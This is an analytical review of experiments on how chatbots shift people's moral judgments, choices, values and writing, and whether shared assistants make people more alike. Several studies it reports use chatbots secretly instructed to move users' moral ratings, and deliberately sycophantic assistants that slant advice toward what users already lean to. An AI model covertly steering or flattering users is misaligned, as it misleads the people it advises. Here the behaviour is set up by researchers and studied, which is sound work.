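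People in that experiment gave their judgments right after reading the advice. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked people for their judgments again two weeks later. They had 53 people in Hong Kong rate the immorality of eight acts from 1 to 9. One was a man loudly telling his wife that the dinner she had cooked tasted awful. After rating four of the acts, participants discussed each for five minutes with a chatbot secretly instructed to move their rating toward the middle of the scale. After rating the other four, they chatted about neutral topics, such as whether they preferred cats or dogs.

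| | First rating | Right after the chat | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for a stricter view (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Chatbot argued for a more lenient view (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Neutral chat (47 people) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

The immediate effect seems real, since ratings hardly changed after neutral chats. The lasting effect is less certain because extreme ratings tend to move toward the middle when people rate the same act again. Teng and colleagues checked for this using acts that people had first rated above 5 and then not discussed. Those ratings held steady during the session but fell over the next two weeks, so some of the apparent lasting effect may be this ordinary movement toward the middle. The abstract's claim that the influence grew stronger is also doubtful, because the changes between the second and third ratings were small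 enough to be due to chance.

This chatbot narrowed the range of people's ratings because the researchers told it to aim for the middle. Ordinary assistants have no such instruction, so the experiment shows that a chatbot can have this effect in five minutes, but not that ChatGPT normally does.

A larger experiment gives better evidence that the influence lasts. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) had 124 people judge 20 moral dilemmas on three occasions. On the second occasion, participants first discussed each dilemma with one of two versions of GPT-4o, one that argued from moral rules and one that argued from whatever would produce the best overall consequences. Right afterward, the two groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations in how much they favored rules and by 0.98 in how much they favored good consequences. Two weeks later, the differences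 were 0.53 and 0.73. More than half of the influence remained, although participants were judging the same dilemmas again and may have remembered some of the arguments.

The two versions of GPT-4o made their two groups of users less alike. The leading assistants could have the same effect if they reasoned differently from one another about morality. If they all reasoned alike, their lasting influence would move all their users in the same direction.

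People may also keep a view longer if it convinced them than if they adopted it just to avoid disapproval. *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (Venerina, Koch and colleagues, 2026) compared conformity to an AI with conformity to a group of people in 165 participants in Russia. Some joined a video call with six actors who all gave the same unpopular answers to moral dilemmas. Others heard a robotic voice give those answers, with or without a sentence or two of reasoning. They believed the voice was an AI, but it was recorded. Everyone answered aloud and then filled in a private form.

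The AI that gave reasons influenced people about as much as the six actors did, and the AI that gave only answers had less influence. However, the paper describes its conformity measure confusingly. The measure seems to count closeness to the control group's answers as conformity, even though the actors and the AI were supposed to contradict those answers. The difference between spoken and written answers is easier to interpret. People's spoken answers differed from what they wrote privately 56% of the time with the actors, 2.6% with the AI that gave reasons, and 0.8% with the AI that gave only answers.

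Venerina and colleagues suggest that an AI's reasoning may change people's minds more lastingly than group pressure does, but they didn't question participants again later, so this is a guess. Group pressure can also make people behave more alike without changing their minds. A family that expects everyone to ignore an insult can keep them all quiet at dinner whatever they privately think, whereas an AI assistant isn't there to disapprove if someone speaks up.

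### What limits uptake

Distrust of AI seems likely to limit how often people act on its advice. In interviews after the Russian experiment, people who had heard only the AI's answers called it a "soulless machine" or supposed that it needed more training. One said that a crowd might judge him, but asked what an AI was going to do to him. Participants who had heard the AI's reasoning were more respectful. In the trolley experiments, however, ChatGPT's advice influenced people as much without an argument as with one. The Russian participants may have wanted reasons because the AI's answers went against what most people there believe.

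Distrust doesn't always protect people from influence. When Cheng and colleagues labeled the same replies as coming from a human or from an AI, participants trusted the "human" replies more and rated them as better, but the label made no significant difference to how right participants felt or how willing they were to apologize. *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas* (Ikeda, 2024) found that people's susceptibility to ChatGPT's advice was unrelated to their trust in AI. People who feared being wrong were more susceptible to advice from both ChatGPT and experts.

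In two studies with 1,925 people, Ikeda found that ChatGPT's advice had about as much effect as an expert's, but not on every decision. It had the least effect on decisions based on negative emotions, and it failed to persuade people to take a small reward immediately. The result on negative emotions matters for family quarrels, since someone who is still furious about an insult may be hard for any adviser to persuade.

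Other people probably do more than distrust to keep people from following AI advice. Participants in the British trial had two or three weeks before reporting what they had done, and many presumably talked to friends and relatives in that time. None of these experiments tested what people do when a friend or relative disagrees with the assistant's advice. Friends and relatives also react to what a person does. Anat Perry, a social psychologist quoted in Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*, calls this "social friction" and thinks people learn from it. For example, a woman who decides not to apologize may change her mind when her husband stops speaking to her. Some advice also requires another person's cooperation. If an assistant recommends a private talk with a sister-in-law, she has to agree to it.

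People often don't do what they intend to do. In the British trial, people rated their intention to follow the advice right after the conversation, and that rating predicted whether they later reported following it better than their other ratings did. That is reassuring for experiments that measure only intentions, but Cheng and colleagues didn't check whether anyone in the live conversations went on to apologize. Teng and colleagues found a similar gap between judging and wanting to act. Their chatbot changed how immoral people thought an act was, but two weeks later it had no reliable overall effect on how much they wanted to punish the person responsible. People probably follow through more often when the assistant writes the apology, since they only have to send it.

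## Whether people who consult assistants decide more alike

In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, the economists John Conlon and Peter Schwardmann found that people who leaned in opposite directions ended up closer together after consulting an assistant that tends to take the user's side. Most researchers who study decisions expect such advice to leave people at least as far apart as they started, for example when one woman is inclined to let her sister-in-law's insult pass and another is inclined to answer back.

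In March 2026, researchers gave 1,510 Americans ten decision problems each, from a set of 30 that economists often study. The problems included investing $1,000, forecasting a company's earnings, pricing coffee and sharing money with strangers. Most of the problems involved real money, because the researchers carried out one of each participant's decisions at the end.

The dictator game, a standard test of generosity, shows how each problem worked. The participant had $3 and could send any part of it to a stranger. Whatever she sent would double, though there was a 10% chance that the stranger would never get it. She first said whether she was leaning toward sending "little or nothing" or "a substantial amount". Then one of three things happened at random:

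- She made her decision straight away.
- She discussed the problem for about three minutes with an assistant that imitated ChatGPT's style, then decided.
- She did the same with a more sycophantic version, which had instructions to help her feel confident in her leaning.

Every participant went through all three, on different problems. Conlon and Schwardmann then compared the average choices of people who had leaned high with those of people who had leaned low. They measured the gap in standard deviations of the choices people made without a chat.

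The gap was 1.03 without a chat and 0.81 after an ordinary chat, with both sides moving by about the same amount. It shrank in 25 of the 30 problems, though the evidence was at least moderately good in only ten. In one problem, about the price of coffee, the gap seemed to grow.

Of the considerations the ordinary assistant raised, 62% favored what the participant was already leaning toward. In the more sycophantic version the share was 77%, but the gap shrank by only 0.03, which could easily be chance. The extra flattery may have weakened the convergence slightly, but it didn't push people apart.

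The researchers also asked 249 experts in economics, psychology, computer science and related fields to predict the effect of a sycophantic assistant, and 82.3% expected it to widen the gap. The experts had just answered questions about sycophancy, which probably encouraged that prediction. Only one in ten predicted as much convergence as the experiment found.

Comparing the two versions of the assistant also gives a rough estimate of what would happen if developers removed sycophancy altogether. Raising the share of supporting considerations by 15 percentage points reduced convergence by 0.18. If the same relationship holds in the other direction, an assistant that argued equally for both sides would shrink the gap by about 0.36, or a third of its original size. This estimate extrapolates beyond the data, but the products people use may already be closer to that balance than the ordinary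 assistant in the experiment. When Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same opening messages to 102 other models, about three quarters were less sycophantic than that assistant.

### When the decision affects someone else

Investing and forecasting have little to do with family quarrels, but eight of the 30 problems are more relevant because they involved a moral trade-off, such as one between a participant's own interest and other people's. Four problems were strategic, meaning that the result depended on what another player did, and three of those were also among the eight.

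| | Gap without a chat | Change after ordinary chat (95% margin) | Change after more sycophantic chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 problems | 0.92 | −0.14 (±0.07) | 0.00 |
| Moral or social problems | 0.91 | −0.07 (±0.14) | +0.08 |
| All other problems | 0.93 | −0.16 (±0.09) | −0.03 |
| Strategic problems | 0.64 | −0.12 (±0.22) | −0.09 |

The overall change here is 0.14 instead of 0.22 because this breakdown uses how certain people were, rather than what they chose, in three yes-or-no problems.

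Convergence on moral problems was less than half as large as on the other problems, and was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Conlon and Schwardmann point out that the difference between moral and other problems is not statistically significant either. They plot the dictator game and the other problems one by one, but each has only about 170 decisions per condition, too few to conclude much about any one problem.

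On the moral problems, chatting may have made people slightly more generous, whichever way they had leaned beforehand. In most of these problems, a higher choice meant giving, contributing or cooperating more. After an ordinary chat, people who had leaned toward the lower choice moved up by 0.10, and those who had leaned toward the higher one moved up by 0.03. After the more sycophantic chat, the two groups moved up by 0.06 and 0.14 respectively. Only the 0.14 shift clearly differs from zero, so the evidence is weak.

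Two of the published conversations show how advice could have that effect. Both are about a game in which three strangers each have $3 and can put some of it into a common fund, which grows by a fifth before they share it equally. One participant was leaning toward contributing little but mentioned usually giving at least half. The ordinary assistant suggested "a moderate amount (like 40-50%)", and the participant put in $1.61. Another participant with the same leaning told the more sycophantic assistant that people had been ungenerous in the past. That assistant called this experience "a valuable guide", and the participant put in nothing.

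The researchers picked these conversations as illustrations, so they may not be typical. But an assistant could advise anyone to contribute "a moderate amount", whatever they were leaning toward. If it gave everyone this advice, contributions would cluster around half.

In another experiment with real money, reported in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people decided on a donation after talking to a chatbot, talking to another person or getting no advice. Donations did not differ between the conditions, although participants thought the chatbots more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers. This doesn't contradict the convergence result, because comparing average donations would not detect convergence. In the 30 decision problems, the people who leaned high came down by 0.11 and the people who leaned low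 went up by 0.10, so the overall average hardly moved.

### Why an agreeable assistant can bring people together

Conlon and Schwardmann think the main reason is information. On the seven problems with a correct answer, an ordinary chat reduced people's errors by 0.12 standard deviations. Across all the problems, decisions converged more when the assistant stated more checkable facts or raised more points against the participant's leaning. They didn't converge more when the conversation was longer or the assistant asked more questions, so the effect probably isn't just from having time to reflect. These are correlations within the experiment, though, so they can't prove what caused the convergence.

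A small model shows how slanted advice can still bring people together. Suppose a user's own estimate of the best choice is $\mu_i$ and the assistant's is $s$. The assistant slants what it tells her by an amount $\beta$ toward her side, which is $d_i = +1$ if she leans high and $-1$ if she leans low. She expects a slant of $\bar\beta$ and subtracts it. If she gives the corrected advice a weight of $w$, she chooses

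$$a_i = (1-w)\,\mu_i + w\,\bigl(s + (\beta - \bar\beta)\,d_i\bigr)$$

When she guesses the slant correctly, it cancels out. Two users who start on opposite sides then both move toward $s$, and the gap between them shrinks by the fraction $w$. In the experiment the gap shrank by 21%, so on this account people gave the assistant about a fifth of the weight and their own opinion the rest. The more sycophantic version slanted its advice more than people expected, and they mistook the extra slant for real support.

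Under the model, people who know assistants well should converge more, since they know how much flattery to discount. The gap did shrink more among participants who used AI at least weekly (by 0.26) than among the rest (by 0.10). But the regular users also found the conversations more useful, so a simpler explanation is that they may have given the advice more weight. Either way, convergence could grow as more people become regular users.

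Information might not play the same role in a quarrel. In the common-fund game, an assistant can work out that each dollar a player contributes brings back only 40 cents, which the player may not have realized. It has no such facts about the sister-in-law, because all its information about her comes from the person complaining about her. But the model does not require $s$ to be correct. People who treat an assistant's general view of family quarrels as informative will move toward it whether or not it suits their families, and if everyone gets the same view, they will move toward each other.

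The economists suggest that sycophancy may have stronger effects in matters tied to people's identity, and they cite experiments by Cheng and colleagues on personal conflicts. But those experiments gave every participant advice, so they can't show whether an ordinary assistant brings the two sides of a quarrel closer together or pushes them further apart.

### What the gap leaves out

The gap between two averages is only part of the variety in people's choices. People who lean the same way also differ from each other. If the two sides are equally large and equally varied, then

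$$\text{total variance} = \text{variance within each side} + \tfrac{1}{4}\,(\text{gap})^2$$

The researchers scaled the choices so that the total variance (the square of the standard deviation) is 1 without a chat. The two sides were close to equal in size in most problems, so a gap of 1.03 between them accounts for 0.26 of the variance. The other 0.74 lies within the sides.

Conlon and Schwardmann report how far apart the two averages were but not how much the choices varied around each average. The table shows three possibilities that fit their result.

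| | Gap | Variance from the gap | Variance within each side | Total variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No chat | 1.03 | 0.26 | 0.74 | 1.00 |
| Chat, with no change within each side | 0.81 | 0.16 | 0.74 | 0.90 |
| Chat, with everyone moving 21% of the way toward the same point | 0.81 | 0.16 | 0.46 | 0.62 |
| Chat, with more variety within each side | 0.81 | 0.16 | 0.84 | 1.00 |

So the same change in the gap could mean that people's choices lost 38% of their variance, 10% or none. If only the gap changes, the overall standard deviation falls by just 5%, and a rise of about 13% in the variance within each side would cancel that fall.

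The model of slanted advice predicts the largest loss of variety, provided the assistant has the same view whoever asks and everyone gives it equal weight. But people surely differ in how much they listen, and an assistant's advice varies somewhat between conversations. Both differences add variety back. The smaller errors on problems with a correct answer suggest that choices became more alike there, though errors can also shrink because everyone moves in the same direction. The researchers could settle the question for all 30 problems by computing the spread within each side from their existing data.

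The gap is a particularly poor guide when people choose between separate actions, as they do in most quarrels. For example, half the people might lean toward a private talk and half toward letting the insult pass. Without advice, 90% of each side do what they were leaning toward. After a chat, another 10% of each side change their minds, so only 80% follow their original leaning.

The gap between the two sides in how many talk privately has dropped from 80 percentage points to 60. But the population is still split evenly between the two actions, so the effective number is still 2.00. The chats have made it harder to predict what someone will do from her first inclination, but they haven't made people more alike. In the experiment, the three yes-or-no problems contributed heavily to the overall figure of 0.22, and Conlon and Schwardmann acknowledge that the convergence in those problems is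 partly mechanical.

### A shift in values without clear convergence

In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) measured variety more directly, using real dilemmas. They had 200 American adults write advice to strangers in three rounds. One dilemma was whether to take a better job in another city when a partner wanted to stay. Another involved an 18-year-old with a sports scholarship whose stepfather wanted him to study law, and the third involved a 23-year-old who had signed a lease two hours away from a sibling he helped care for. After writing each piece of advice, participants filled in a questionnaire about their own values.

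Only the second round involved AI. Before writing, 150 participants discussed the dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes, while the other 50 read a fixed AI-written text about it. The assistants had instructions to help people think without recommending anything or promoting any values.

The questionnaire compared personal values, such as independence and success, with social ones, such as tradition and care for others. On a six-point scale, people who had talked to an assistant moved toward personal values by 0.31 to 0.43 points more than the readers did. The shift was 0.37 standard deviations for Gemini, 0.46 for Claude and 0.51 for ChatGPT. It came mainly from higher ratings for achievement and power, while ratings for caring about others hardly changed. By the third round, the difference from the readers had disappeared.

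This shift was shared and short-lived. To see whether people also became more alike, Rahman and colleagues measured how far each person's values were from the average of the others in the same group. Right after the conversations, this distance had fallen by about 5% for ChatGPT users, 8% for Claude users and 21% for Gemini users, relative to the readers. None of these falls was statistically significant, but the study could reliably detect only falls of about 25% or more. If talking to an assistant reduced the spread of people's values by 5%, as the decision experiment suggests when only the gap changes, this study would very probably have missed it. Detecting a change that small would take roughly 1,300 people in each group instead of 50.

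In the third round, values varied about 27% less among the three assistants' combined users than among the readers. The users differed less in how strongly they favored some values over others, but they continued to disagree about which values mattered most. For example, one person might rate achievement 6 and tradition 1, while another rates them 4 and 3. Both favor achievement, but the first person does so much more strongly. Differences of this kind became smaller.

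The reduction is hard to interpret because it appeared only after the common shift had faded, and about half of it came from the readers becoming more varied. It held up under many checks, so it probably isn't a fluke of one measure. The researchers are right that people didn't detectably converge on the same priorities, but the study doesn't show that variety was unaffected.

The finding about the written advice is weaker. Each assistant said very similar things to different people, and participants reused words and ideas from their conversations, yet the advice they wrote didn't become more alike than the comparison group's. But everyone in the comparison group who had the same dilemma had read the same AI-written text, so shared AI text could have made advice more alike in both groups. The comparison can show whether talking to an assistant has more effect than reading the same text as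 everyone else, but it can't show what effect either has compared with using no AI.

The researchers compared the texts' overall meaning using embeddings and didn't count how many people recommended each option. Most of the variation they found came from which dilemma a text was about, so two people who wrote about the job offer could get similar scores even if one said to take it and the other said to stay. Counting the recommendations would have been simpler and more informative.

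### Fitting the two results together

The results of the two experiments are compatible. Conlon and Schwardmann found that people with opposite leanings moved closer together, which may or may not have made the whole group less varied. Rahman and colleagues measured variety across the whole group but couldn't have detected a small change.

The tasks also gave assistants different opportunities to influence people. In the decision problems, the assistant could supply facts, point out a risk or suggest an amount, and participants then made their own choice. In the study of dilemmas, it could only raise considerations, and participants then answered general questions about what mattered to them. Someone can take an assistant's suggestion about $3 without changing her values, and a ten-minute shift in her values may not affect anything she does.

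The most important difference is that a fall in variety takes a larger sample to detect than a rise in one choice, and this affects nearly all the research on this question. In the made-up quarrel, moving 15% of people to a private talk raised the share who have one from 30% to 40.5%, but lowered variety, measured by the effective number, only from 3.60 to 3.47. Researchers comparing advised and unadvised people would need about 320 in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the rise in private talks, and about 2,400 in each for the same chance of detecting the fall in variety.

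An experiment can therefore easily be large enough to show that advice moves people but far too small to show whether it makes them more alike. This may be why the literature has so many findings about shifts in the average. For example, Lyu and colleagues found that a chatbot arguing from moral rules raised people's support for such rules by 0.77 standard deviations compared with a control group. That is a large effect on the average, but it doesn't show whether the differences between people grew or shrank.

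A very large effect on variety would be easy to detect. If advice moved 60% of people to a private talk, a study would need fewer than 50 people in each group to detect the drop in variety. No study has found such a drop, but this is only weak evidence against a dramatic effect from a single conversation, because so few studies have measured variety in what people do.

### The missing study

No published study seems to have followed people for months, recorded how they treated each other, and compared the variety of that behavior with and without an assistant. A few come partway:

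- *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) had 2,028 British adults talk to a chatbot every weekday for four weeks. It varied how much the chatbot sought a relationship with them and measured the psychological effects.
- *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) had people talk to ChatGPT every day for 28 days, some of them about personal topics, and asked whether they would choose an AI or a person to discuss personal issues.
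- *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) followed users of the companion app Replika for three weeks and asked about their social health and relationships.
- *Tailored to you* (2026) studied personalized chatbots over five days and asked people whether they would act on that day's advice.

The British study is the largest, but comparing two groups to detect a modest fall in variety would require more than twice as many people. Relationship quality and well-being also don't show whether people behave more alike, since couples could become happier by all handling their arguments in the same way or by handling them in different ways.

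A decisive trial would need at least three groups. People in the first would all take their questions about other people to the same ordinary assistant. People in the second could ask anyone except an AI. The third group would use an assistant with the same tone and quality as the first, but instructed to vary its recommendations between users when several were reasonable. Comparing the two assistant groups would separate the effect of sharing a source from the effect of getting more advice.

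Before receiving any advice, participants would say what they were inclined to do, as in the decision experiment. A day or two later, they would report what they had done. Where possible, the other person involved would report it too, since a woman may remember a private talk with her sister-in-law as calmer than the sister-in-law does. People who didn't know which group a report came from would sort the actions into two sets of categories chosen in advance, one broad and one more detailed.

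Participants' real quarrels would differ, and if the people with assistants started avoiding certain arguments, the two groups would no longer be responding to the same situations. The trial would therefore also need a few situations that everyone faced. For example, researchers could pair each participant on a small task with an actor posing as another participant, have the actor take credit for the participant's work, and observe the response. Ethics boards often allow mild deception like this if researchers explain it afterward.

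The trial should also record several decisions from each person. *The Basic B\*\*\* Effect* (2025), a study of AI agents that make choices for people, found that personalized agents' choices were more distinctive to each person than generic agents' choices, but less varied within each person. If the trial recorded only one quarrel from each woman, researchers couldn't tell whether an assistant was making her more like other people or more like her usual self.

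Researchers should keep measuring behavior after people stop asking for advice. In the interviews for *From Content to Strategy* (2026), people who said AI had helped their relationships tended to use it less over time, partly because they had learned to manage without it. If they were still applying what they had learned, they could keep behaving alike long after their use had dropped. About half of the interviewees saw little or no effect on their relationships, but people can't easily tell whether they have become more like strangers who use the same app.

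The biggest practical obstacle is keeping thousands of people away from AI for six months. Researchers could avoid this by giving a random half of participants free access and regular reminders to use it, then comparing everyone who got the offer with everyone who didn't. This would shrink the difference between the groups and so require a larger sample, probably well above 2,400 per group for any one kind of quarrel.

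Companies that run assistants could do part of this research much more cheaply. A company could randomly vary which reasonable option its assistant mentions first, then ask consenting users a week later what they did. Varying the order would take a small change to the assistant's instructions, and a company with hundreds of millions of users could collect enough reports of how people dealt with rude relatives within days.

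## What assistants do to the variety of writing, speech and personal messages

Researchers have far better measurements of how sharing one model affects people's writing than of how it affects their conduct, because texts are easy to collect and compare. Some of the evidence on writing also applies directly to conduct, because sending a personal message is itself an act. When a woman texts her sister-in-law an apology that an assistant wrote, the assistant has shaped how she apologized. The rest of the evidence is useful as an analogy for how people might behave in person.

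### Essays and stories

*Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?* (Padmakumar and He, 2023) describes one of the first experiments, in which 38 freelance writers produced 300 short essays on ten topics. In each session, a writer wrote one essay alone, one with GPT-3 and one with InstructGPT. OpenAI had trained GPT-3 only to predict text, and InstructGPT was a version it had trained further on human feedback. Writers could ask the model for five possible continuations at any point, and each model wrote about a third of the text in the essays it helped with.

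Essays written with InstructGPT shared more of their main points than essays written alone. On a word-overlap scale from 0 to 1, the average similarity between different writers' main points was 0.154 for essays written alone and 0.166 for those written with InstructGPT, a rise of about 8%. Essays written with GPT-3 scored 0.158, not significantly different from writing alone. This fits the evidence that variety disappears mainly in post-training. The sentences people wrote themselves stayed as varied as before, so the essays became more alike because they contained the model's sentences, not because the writers imitated it.

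In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) had 293 people write eight-sentence stories for young readers. Some wrote without help, some could ask GPT-4 for one story idea, and some could ask for up to five. Another 600 people rated the stories. Access to up to five ideas raised ratings of novelty by 8.1% and of usefulness (roughly, how publishable a story was) by 9.0%. The least inventive writers gained the most.

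The stories also became more alike. On a 100-point scale, a story's similarity to the rest of its group rose by 0.87 points when writers could get one idea from the AI and by 0.72 when they could get five. The unaided stories' scores spanned only 8.1 points, so the rise was about a tenth of that range. Each writer had a good reason to use the AI, and none could see its effect on the group.

The loss of variety is larger when AI writes everything. *Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026) cites three studies by Moon, Green and Kushlev in which human-written essays added two to eight times as much to a group's range of ideas as GPT-4's essays. Most people who use an assistant contribute something themselves, so it is more useful to ask how the loss depends on what they contribute.

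### Who writes the final version

*Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (Nguyen, Tschiatschek and colleagues, 2026) reports the best experiment on how assistants affect the variety of writing. About 2,250 people wrote very short stories or proposed explanations for odd events, such as stars vanishing from the sky one by one. People attributed the vanishing stars to a passing cloud, energy-stealing aliens, or an artist erasing an illusion. Three published AI answers all involved dark matter or something like it: a sheet of dark matter, a sheet of creatures resembling it, and a wave of it.

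The researchers defined diversity as the average difference in meaning between two randomly chosen answers. If a fraction *x* of people use the AI, then

$$D(x) = (1-x)^2 D_H + x^2 D_A + 2x(1-x)\,D_{HA}$$

where $D_H$ is the diversity among people working alone, $D_A$ is the diversity among people using the AI, and $D_{HA}$ is the average difference between an answer from one group and an answer from the other. The three terms cover the three possible pairs: two people without AI, two with it, and one of each.

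In most of the experiment, the researchers assigned people to work with or without AI, then combined the two groups' answers in different proportions. In a smaller study with GPT-5.4, people chose whether to use AI. The table shows the smaller study's results for the vanishing stars and three similar puzzles, with the scores of people who worked without AI set to 1.

| What the AI offered | Share who accepted | Diversity | Quality | Time taken |
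|---|---|---|---|---|
| A finished answer to copy | 50% | 0.84 | 1.24 | 0.60 |
| A draft for the person to finish | 53% | 0.94 | 1.03 | 0.79 |
| Ideas, with the person writing the answer | 67% | 1.05 | 0.95 | 0.88 |

Copying from the AI produced the best answers in the least time but reduced diversity the most. When the AI supplied only ideas, diversity was slightly higher than without it. In the main experiment, when everyone used the AI this way, the explanations were still slightly more diverse, but the stories were slightly less so.

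If everyone copied, diversity would fall well below the 0.84 for copying. The researchers' own mix of equal numbers of human and AI answers had a diversity of 0.83. From that result, the formula gives a diversity of only 0.32 when everyone copies, if AI answers differ from human ones about as much as human answers differ from each other. The first half of the population to start copying would lower diversity by 0.17, and the second half would lower it by another 0.51, because early on most people who copy are still being compared with people who don't.

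Diversity could also rise before it fell, especially when the AI's answers came from a mixture of five models playing different characters. In the made-up quarrel, for example, advice to ask a relative increased the variety of responses at first and later reduced it. The mixture of models preserved more diversity than a single model in most settings, even when people left the final wording to the AI.

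People often write a draft themselves and ask an assistant only to tidy it. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) suggests that even this can change the draft's meaning. The researchers took 86 student essays on self-driving cars from 2021, before ChatGPT existed, along with expert feedback on each, and had three models revise them. The students' own revisions had changed the meaning a little, in many different directions. The models' revisions changed it more, and in much the same direction for every essay.

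This happened even when the researchers asked only for grammar corrections. One student had concluded that "perhaps America is not ready" for self-driving cars, and Claude Haiku removed the "perhaps" when it corrected the grammar. Losing a word like that could matter a good deal in a message to a relative.

Abdulhai and colleagues report that the revised essays were also less diverse. Their other main result is that, in an experiment with 100 people, those who had a model write much of their essay on whether money leads to happiness were far more likely to take a neutral position. This result is harder to interpret because the participants chose how much to use the model, and people without a firm opinion may have left more of the writing to it.

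### Indian and American writers

Shared writing tools can also reduce the differences between groups. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2024), 60 Indians and 58 Americans wrote in English about a favorite food, public figure and festival, and then wrote an email asking their boss for two weeks' leave. Some got suggestions from GPT-4o as they typed. For those who did, the suggestions supplied about half of the Indians' text and 42% of the Americans'.

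The similarity between an Indian's text and an American's averaged 0.48 without AI suggestions and 0.54 with them. Texts by people from the same country also became more alike, but by less. The Indians' writing moved toward the Americans' usual style more than the Americans' writing moved toward the Indians'. One Indian who wrote about Diwali without AI described worshipping the goddess Laxmi with family. Another, who had suggestions, wrote about family gatherings and "joyous celebrations".

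The email task is the closest of the four to interpersonal conduct. The researchers trained a simple program to guess each writer's country from the email, and its accuracy fell from 82.9% without suggestions to 60% with them. Always guessing "Indian" would have been right 55% of the time, because 36 of the 65 people with suggestions were Indian. The emails written with suggestions therefore contained almost nothing the program could use to tell the two nationalities apart, although 65 emails is a small sample.

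Something similar seems to be happening outside experiments. *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* (2026) reports that recent research abstracts show weaker traces of their authors' native languages than older ones. The traces weakened much further when a model rewrote whole abstracts, but real authors use AI more selectively.

### Words people say aloud

Written text can't show whether people have absorbed a model's habits, because they may have pasted its words. Speech is better evidence, provided the speaker isn't reading from a script. In *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (2024), Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues found that words ChatGPT favors, such as "delve", were spreading in academic talks on YouTube, but speakers often prepare those talks in writing. The researchers have since extended the study to podcasts up to April 2026.

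They therefore turned to podcasts and removed scripted episodes in two steps. First, they kept only episodes in which at least two speakers took turns at least four times in a ten-minute stretch. Then they used a program to classify from the audio whether the talk was spontaneous. They had trained it on the judgments of people who listened for signs such as "um", hesitations and self-corrections, and it was right about 90% of the time. The two steps left 824,634 episodes.

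For each word, the researchers built a comparison from words that ChatGPT doesn't favor and whose use had followed a similar trend before ChatGPT's release. Between 13 and 18 months after the release, the share of science and technology podcast episodes containing "delve" was 44% above the comparison. The share rose by about 30% in education and business podcasts and fell slightly in sports podcasts. Of the 36 words ChatGPT favored most, 28 became more common, though the rise was clear for only 13.

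Use of "delve" then declined. By the last six months of the data it was 15% below the comparison in science and technology podcasts and 35% below in a sample across all subjects. Yakura and colleagues suggest that speakers began to avoid the word once it was widely known as a sign of AI, and newer versions of ChatGPT also used it less. "Meticulous" and "boast", which attracted less attention, stayed more common. People might likewise stop using the word "boundaries" with relatives if it began to sound like something a chatbot would say.

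Podcasts can't show whether speakers learned a word from ChatGPT or from each other, so the researchers also ran an experiment. They had 496 people play a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that consistently used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup". After three minutes of unrelated puzzles, the participants described new pictures aloud without the chatbot. They used the chatbot's word in 58% of cases and the alternative in 23%. Only 3% had noticed anything about the chatbot's vocabulary.

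People can clearly pick up an assistant's words without copying or reading them. But they shifted in the same direction, and because "delve" was uncommon, the shift may even have made vocabulary more varied. Words that ChatGPT avoids did not become correspondingly rarer.

People may also pick up some of an assistant's language while talking to it. *Who Accommodates Whom?* (Chen, Guan and Jeong, 2026) analyzed 1,319 real conversations with GPT-4o and found that users' pronouns gradually became more like the assistant's. In recorded conversations between two people, the speakers' use of small grammatical words became slightly less alike. The researchers measured changes only within conversations, so the users' shift may not have lasted after the conversation ended.

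### The argument that thinking narrows too

Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2025), of the University of Southern California, argue in *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* that widespread use of the same models narrows people's perspectives and ways of reasoning as well as their language. They published the argument in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* in March 2026. Grimmett, in the university's own account, *AI may be making us think and write more alike*, calls it an opinion paper.

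The claim about language has the most support. It rests on writing experiments like those described above and on signs that style is becoming less varied on Reddit and in scientific papers. The claim about perspectives also draws on experiments, including one by Agarwal and colleagues and one by Jakesch and colleagues. In the Jakesch experiment, people who wrote with a model moved toward its opinion, but the researchers had deliberately slanted the model, and people again shifted in the same direction.

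The claim about reasoning is mostly conjecture. The most relevant experiment Sourati and colleagues cite is by Anderson and colleagues. People in it who brainstormed with ChatGPT produced more ideas, and more detailed ones, but the ideas varied less across users. This shows what people thought of, but gives little evidence of how they reasoned. Sourati and colleagues also worry that people will adopt the step-by-step reasoning that models display, but they cite no experiment in which this happened. They acknowledge that nobody has tracked people's reasoning over long periods of AI use.

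According to Grimmett, Sourati adds that people who don't use AI will feel pressure to write and talk like those who do. This is plausible, but he describes it as what he would feel himself, not as a finding. The paper also attributes the growing similarity partly to text prediction, which favors common phrases. This is doubtful, because writing with GPT-3, which had learned only to predict text, did not make essays significantly more alike.

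### When AI adds variety

The clearest contrary result comes from *How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas* (Ashkinaze, Mendelsohn and colleagues, 2024). In this experiment, 844 volunteers thought of creative uses for everyday objects such as a tire or a shoe. Each volunteer first saw example answers, some from earlier participants and, in most groups, some from ChatGPT. The volunteers' own answers then became examples for later participants.

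People who saw many AI examples produced a more varied collection of ideas than people who saw only human ones, though the ideas were no more creative. A few AI examples made little difference. Among people who saw only human examples, ideas grew more alike as the chain went on because people were imitating one another, and the AI examples seem to have interrupted that.

This explains much of the apparent conflict with Doshi and Hauser. Their unaided writers never saw each other's stories, so AI introduced a shared influence among people who had been working independently. Ashkinaze and colleagues' participants already had a shared influence, and AI gave them an alternative to it. They also saw the AI's ideas mixed in with other people's and had to write their own answers.

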